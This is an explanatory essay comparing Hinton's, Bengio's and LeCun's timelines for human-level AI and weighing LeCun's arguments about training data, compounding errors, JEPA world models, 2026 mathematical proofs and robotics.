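Hinton changed the question to how long it would be before a machine always wins a debate with a person. He thought this would happen "fairly definitely within twenty years", or by 2045. This test is demanding because the machine must beat every human opponent, but it requires no physical skill, so a machine could pass it and still fail LeCun's comparison with a cat.

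Bengio saw no reason machines could not eventually do almost everything people can. He pointed to data on how far ahead AI systems can plan, and said that if the trend continued, AI would reach the level of an employee in about five years, or around 2030. But he limited this estimate to one category of engineering tasks and said, "I'm not saying it will happen". He then repeated that AI that does research could help robotics catch up.

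The Singju Post published a full transcript, but it swaps LeCun's and Bengio's names in the final round, so LeCun appears to predict AI at an employee's level within five years. Two summaries of the Financial Times report identify the speakers correctly. PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways* attributes to LeCun the remark that human-level AI will not be an event, and Pace's *Artificial intelligence as human, experts* attributes to Bengio the remark that there is no reason machines could not match people.

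### The three forecasts in calendar years

The limit LeCun gave in April 2026 puts human-level AI after April 2031. Hinton's August 2025 estimate runs from 2030 to 2045, and Bengio's August 2023 estimate runs from 2028 to 2043. All three therefore allow for human-level AI between April 2031 and 2043. If Hinton's newer estimate of "maybe" within ten years replaces his earlier range, the overlap ends in 2036.

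| | Earliest date | Later date given | Chance of a longer wait | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2030 | 2045, then "maybe" by 2036 | 50% beyond 20 years, in an earlier statement | The main principles are probably known |
| Bengio | 2028 | 2043 | At most 10% | Scaling, a missing piece, or AI that does AI research |
| LeCun | After April 2031 | About 2034, in a 2024 statement | "A long tail", with no odds | A new architecture built on world models |

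The earliest dates are only about three years apart, a small gap compared with the uncertainty in any of the forecasts and much smaller than the public quarrel would suggest. But Bengio's 2028 starts a range that he thought would probably include the arrival date, while LeCun's 2031 is only a minimum, so the two can still disagree about whether human-level AI is likely to arrive in the following five years.

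The three differ most on how likely a long delay is. LeCun was 65 when he said in India that the smartest mind ever might not appear in his lifetime, and a man of that age can expect to live about another 20 years, into the mid-2040s. Bengio's closest comparable forecast, made in 2023, was for superhuman AI and left at most a 5% chance that it would arrive after 2043. LeCun gave no percentage, but he clearly considers such a delay more than a remote possibility. Hinton was closer to LeCun when he gave a 50% chance that it would take more than 20 years, and he has since sounded more confident.

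The other main difference is the route to human-level AI. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that Hinton considers LLMs smarter than LeCun does and is "a little more optimistic" about how they might lead to human-level AI. Bengio told the London panel that people should stop calling the newest systems language models, because language modeling is only where they start and developers now train them to act through a series of steps. If he is right, LeCun's prediction about LLMs becomes harder to judge, since a system that reached human level might have begun as an LLM but changed so much that each man could cite it as support for his own view.

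## LeCun's argument that language models will not reach human level

LeCun has three main reasons for thinking that LLMs won't reach human level. Text holds too little information about the world, errors pile up as a model writes, and LLMs can't predict what their actions will do, so they can't plan. Evidence against one of these claims doesn't necessarily refute the others. Even if all three are right, they don't by themselves show that human-level AI is far off.

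### How much a child sees

LeCun's best-known argument that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI compares the amount of data a child sees with the amount of text an LLM trains on. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes per second, the child's brain has received about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes through the eyes. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) at about three bytes each, or 0.6 to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes, which includes almost all the public text on the internet. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports this version of the argument.

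In an earlier version of this comparison, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, LeCun estimated that the child had received about 50 times more data than the language model. He put the optic nerves at 20 megabytes per second and the training text at 2 × 10^13 bytes. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces his calculation of the optic nerve rate, which assumes two eyes, a million nerve fibers per eye, and 10 bytes per second per fiber. His newer rate amounts to one byte per second per fiber. Because his estimate for text also grew, the child now receives less than twice as much data as the model.

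Even 2 megabytes per second may be too high. Other estimates of the optic nerve's data rate range from about 1 to 10 megabits per second. At the top of that range, the child receives 0.7 × 10^14 bytes, about the same as the LLM, and at the bottom, about a tenth of that. The calculation therefore can't show that children receive more data than LLMs do.

The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them. Fridman objected that language is highly compressed. An hour of looking at a wall uses as much of the optic nerve's capacity as an hour of watching someone cook, while one sentence in a physics textbook can condense years of observation. LeCun answered, in Le's copy, that a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its data needs redundancy, because it can't predict anything that has no pattern. That is a good reason to train on video, but in giving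 it LeCun abandons the idea that the number of bytes settles the matter.

People born blind are harder for LeCun to explain, since they reach human-level intelligence with almost no visual data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, and should count the images that models train on as well as the text. LeCun can reply, as he said on the podcast, that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision. But then it is unclear how much sensory data a mind needs, or what kind.

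The point about images matters more for forecasts, because leading models now train on images and video too, so a limit on what text can teach isn't a limit on them. Video is also plentiful. People upload more than 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, which adds up to 16,000 hours, as long as a four-year-old has been awake, about every half hour. If models still learn less about the physical world than a child does, the more likely cause is how they learn from video.

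LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study on October 29, 2026. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, they say it demonstrates that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. This is evidence against the idea that size is enough, but it is weaker evidence against LLMs in general, since developers could also give an LLM better data.

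### Errors that pile up

An LLM generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. LeCun argues that every token carries some risk of making the answer wrong. If that risk is e, and errors are independent and cannot be corrected by later tokens, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tokens. After 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, it is 0.005%.

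Older models did accumulate errors as they wrote. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this in models of the GPT-2 generation and suggested it as a cause of their repetitive, incoherent text. The models had been trained on human writing, but in use they had to continue from their own text, including its mistakes.

LeCun told Fridman that the independence of token errors was "a very strong assumption". *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects it, arguing that most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and context, while a few key tokens account for most of the risk of error. If k of the n tokens are key, the formula becomes (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and non-key tokens.

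Uneven errors alone don't make long answers more likely to be correct, though. An error rate of one in a thousand means ten errors, on average, in 10,000 tokens. If all the risk falls on 100 key tokens, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of a perfect answer is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, slightly lower than if the risk were spread evenly. The argument only works if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer, so that the average error rate falls.

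Correcting errors makes a much bigger difference. If a model catches and repairs 99% of its errors, the effective error rate drops from one in a thousand tokens to one in 100,000, and the chance of a correct result after 10,000 tokens rises from 0.005% to about 90%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because it compares the output with a reference text and assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. That assumption is reasonable for a translation that nobody will revise, but not for code that a person or a model can run and then fix when it fails.

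Agents' success rates provide a rough test. If errors were independent and permanent, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, so they should have completed only about 21% of tasks twice as long. They completed 35%. Success still fell on longer tasks, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The test is rough because the tasks may also differ in more than length.

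The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is a more extreme case. According to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, it has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even with an error rate of one line in a million, the formula would put the chance of a flawless proof at about one in 24 million. The proof is correct because Lean rejects any invalid step, which the author can then replace. So LeCun's formula may be a fairly good description of a model that writes without feedback, but of little use for one that can test its work. Compounding errors remain a worry in fields where nobody can quickly tell whether a step was wrong.

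### World models and JEPA

LeCun's other objection is that LLMs lack four abilities, which he listed at Davos in 2025 as understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning (World Economic Forum's *Debating technology*). He proposes to supply several of these with a world model.

Predicting text is manageable because the list of possible tokens is finite, but there is no such list of possible video frames. LeCun's example on Fridman's podcast is a camera panning across a room. A system might predict that a wall comes next, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. He and his colleagues at Meta tried for about ten years to teach machines about the world by having them predict pixels, and he called one version of this "a complete failure".

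His alternative is JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture, which tries to predict only what is predictable. For a robot with a camera, it works like this:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns the current image, x_t, into a shorter list of numbers, s_t = Enc(x_t). This is the abstract state. It might capture where a cup is but leave out the grain of the table.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this state and a possible action, a_t, and estimates the next state: ŝ_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t).
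3. In training, the encoder also processes the image that really came next, and software adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between ŝ_(t+1) and Enc(x_(t+1)).
4. To act, the system runs many possible sequences of actions through the predictor. It gives each predicted result a cost, such as its distance from the encoded image of a goal, and chooses the sequence with the lowest total.

Training can easily fail if the encoder produces the same numbers for every image, because the prediction is then always perfect even though the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) he describes preventing it as the main difficulty.

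He set out the wider design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The world model is one of several modules, alongside a memory and a module that scores how undesirable a state is. Meta tested part of the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which it trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model could then plan how to pick up and move objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, though these tasks are much simpler than clearing up a kitchen.

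In late May 2026, LeCun's research circle posted two more preprints. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), one contains a formal proof about JEPA and the other finds that current world models are brittle. Tech Times adds that JEPA's guarantees depend heavily on how developers train it. The proof is encouraging for the theory, but the brittleness matters more for a forecast because a household robot must handle unfamiliar rooms and objects.

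Long plans are another problem. LeCun's example is a trip from New York to Paris. The traveler has to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, and eventually moving the muscles needed to stand up, but nobody plans the whole trip at the level of muscle movements. In 2024 LeCun said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels of detail for such a plan, an ability his own design would also need.

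LeCun's claim that LLMs can't plan is also less clearly true than it was. He accepts that some systems do a primitive kind of search, in which an LLM generates many possible answers and another network picks the best. He says these systems are "no longer pure LLMs". That is fair, but it narrows his claim, because the companies he is arguing against don't sell pure LLMs.

LeCun made a better argument at Brown University in April 2026, when he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the results of their actions. A coding agent can often manage without such predictions because it can run a program, read the error message and try again, but a robot that drops and breaks a glass can't undo the damage.

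### Does predicting words require understanding?

Hinton replies that predicting the next word really well requires understanding what came before. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in October 2023, he described a puzzle he had given GPT-4. In the puzzle, the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, yellow paint faded to white within a year, and he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. Getting this right requires working out what will happen to the paint, which is a small piece of world modeling, even though the question and answer are both text.

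Fridman made a similar argument to LeCun. He said that people rarely write down that cups fall when knocked over, but they make jokes that depend on it, and a model could work out how gravity works from enough of those jokes. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about the world isn't in text at all, because people don't need to tell each other what everyone already knows. He also thinks people wrongly assume that a system with fluent language has the other features of intelligence.

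Hinton's argument is strong for facts that affect what people write. A model that has learned nothing about fading paint will predict the answer to his puzzle badly, so training pushes it to learn. But training does little to teach a model things that hardly affect the words people write, such as how hard to grip a wet plate. Both men could therefore be right, since LLMs may understand how paint fades but not how to grip a plate.

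### The mathematical results of 2026

LeCun's claims about reasoning have held up less well than his claims about the physical world. In 2024 he said that LLMs "can't really reason" and that, when they plan, they have to repeat templates from their training. AI has since proved or helped prove two results for which no template existed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library expressed "full confidence" in the proof the next day. AI also proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, in two separate proofs that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered in December.

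In August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers noted that AI had found counterexamples, rather than proofs, for almost all of the most famous problems it had solved (Gowers, 2026, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*), a pattern that lasted about three months. He added that LLMs could also prove difficult statements.

Some critics think the Riemann result shows less than it seems to. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that Alpöge guided the work extensively and that Claude could not have done it alone (Marcus, 2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). This is a good reason not to call it human-level AI, but the claim that LLMs can't reason still fails, because Claude had to write millions of lines of valid argument even with an expert's guidance. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give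 people insight, and nobody yet understands this one. That is a serious complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians, but a machine can reason correctly even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

The result also came earlier than expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters a week earlier had expected a proof in 2035. If so, their forecast was off by nine years on a question much better defined than when human-level AI will arrive.

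LeCun had in effect answered the November results in October, when he told an audience in Seoul that AI only replays existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software, iNews24 reported. He explains this concession by saying that LLMs do well in programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information in the real world is much harder to predict (IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). Proofs and programs consist of discrete symbols, while a robot's cameras and joints produce continuous, noisy data.

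But mathematics and software also have answers that a computer can check. LeCun mentions this in the conversation with Manyika, and it leads to a different forecast. If checking explains the success in these fields, the same methods should also work on physical tasks that a simulator can score, such as stacking boxes or parking a car, whereas if discrete symbols explain it, success in mathematics is little evidence about robots. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything people can definitely test. Marcus wrote in October that OpenAI's mathematical results might be a step toward AGI, or might have "no generality whatsoever" outside fields with checkable answers (Marcus, 2026, *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*). Legal advice and business strategy consist of words but have no automatic check, so rapid progress there would suggest that discrete symbols are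 enough.

### Driving and housework

LeCun's favorite examples of what AI can't do have changed little since 2024. At Columbia University that October, he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, yet no car had reached level 5 autonomy (Currin's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (2024)). Two years later in Seoul, he again said that nobody had built a level 5 car, and added that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training (金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026)).

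Level 5 means driving anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could handle. The driverless taxis that already carry paying passengers in several American cities are level 4, which means they need no driver but work only in certain areas and conditions. LeCun told the Columbia audience that existing autonomous vehicles "cheat". His complaint makes sense if the question is whether they learn as people do, but it may not matter to passengers who arrive safely. The 20 hours are also a little misleading, because the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how objects and people move. LeCun would agree, since this is the knowledge he wants a world model to supply.

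Household robots are further behind. Two days after LeCun spoke in Seoul, Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, presented an example there in which robots completed 70% of their tasks (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). If a chore takes five such tasks in a row and the robot can't retry, it will finish the chore only about 17% of the time. The formula LeCun used against LLMs applies better to robots because their mistakes are harder to undo.

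### From a new architecture to a later date

Even if LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a new architecture, it could still arrive soon, because researchers might find that architecture quickly. To use invented numbers, suppose someone is 80% sure that a new architecture is necessary. They see a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years if it is, and an 80% chance if LLMs are enough. Their overall chance of human-level AI within ten years is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 56%. So someone can mostly agree with LeCun about LLMs and still have a forecast close to Hinton's.

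LeCun's account of the field's history supports both a fast and a slow path. He told Manyika that within 18 months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, practically every phone with speech recognition used it. But he also said that an idea can take five to thirty years to get from publication to an industry, as deep learning did. The delay came before deep learning worked well, after which it spread quickly. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, and four years later it is still in the earlier stage, with its best-known successes in laboratories.

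A new architecture also wouldn't have to replace LLMs. Fridman asked whether JEPA could deal with the physical world while an LLM on top handled tasks such as booking a plane ticket, and LeCun answered "Sure". Garrido made a similar proposal in Seoul, to combine a world model with a vision-language-action model, a type of robot controller that usually starts from a model trained on text and images. If this works, researchers can keep the language, mathematics and programming skills that LLMs already have and add only what is missing. That would take less time than starting again, though joining the parts could be difficult.

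Automated research could shorten the wait further, since LLM-based agents might help find the architecture that LLMs lack. LeCun expects AI to remain a tool for scientists for a long time, something like a staff of diligent research assistants. But even assistants could help find a new way to prevent collapse, because that work is mostly mathematics and code, the two fields LeCun exempts from his criticism of today's AI. Experiments on real robots would still be slow.
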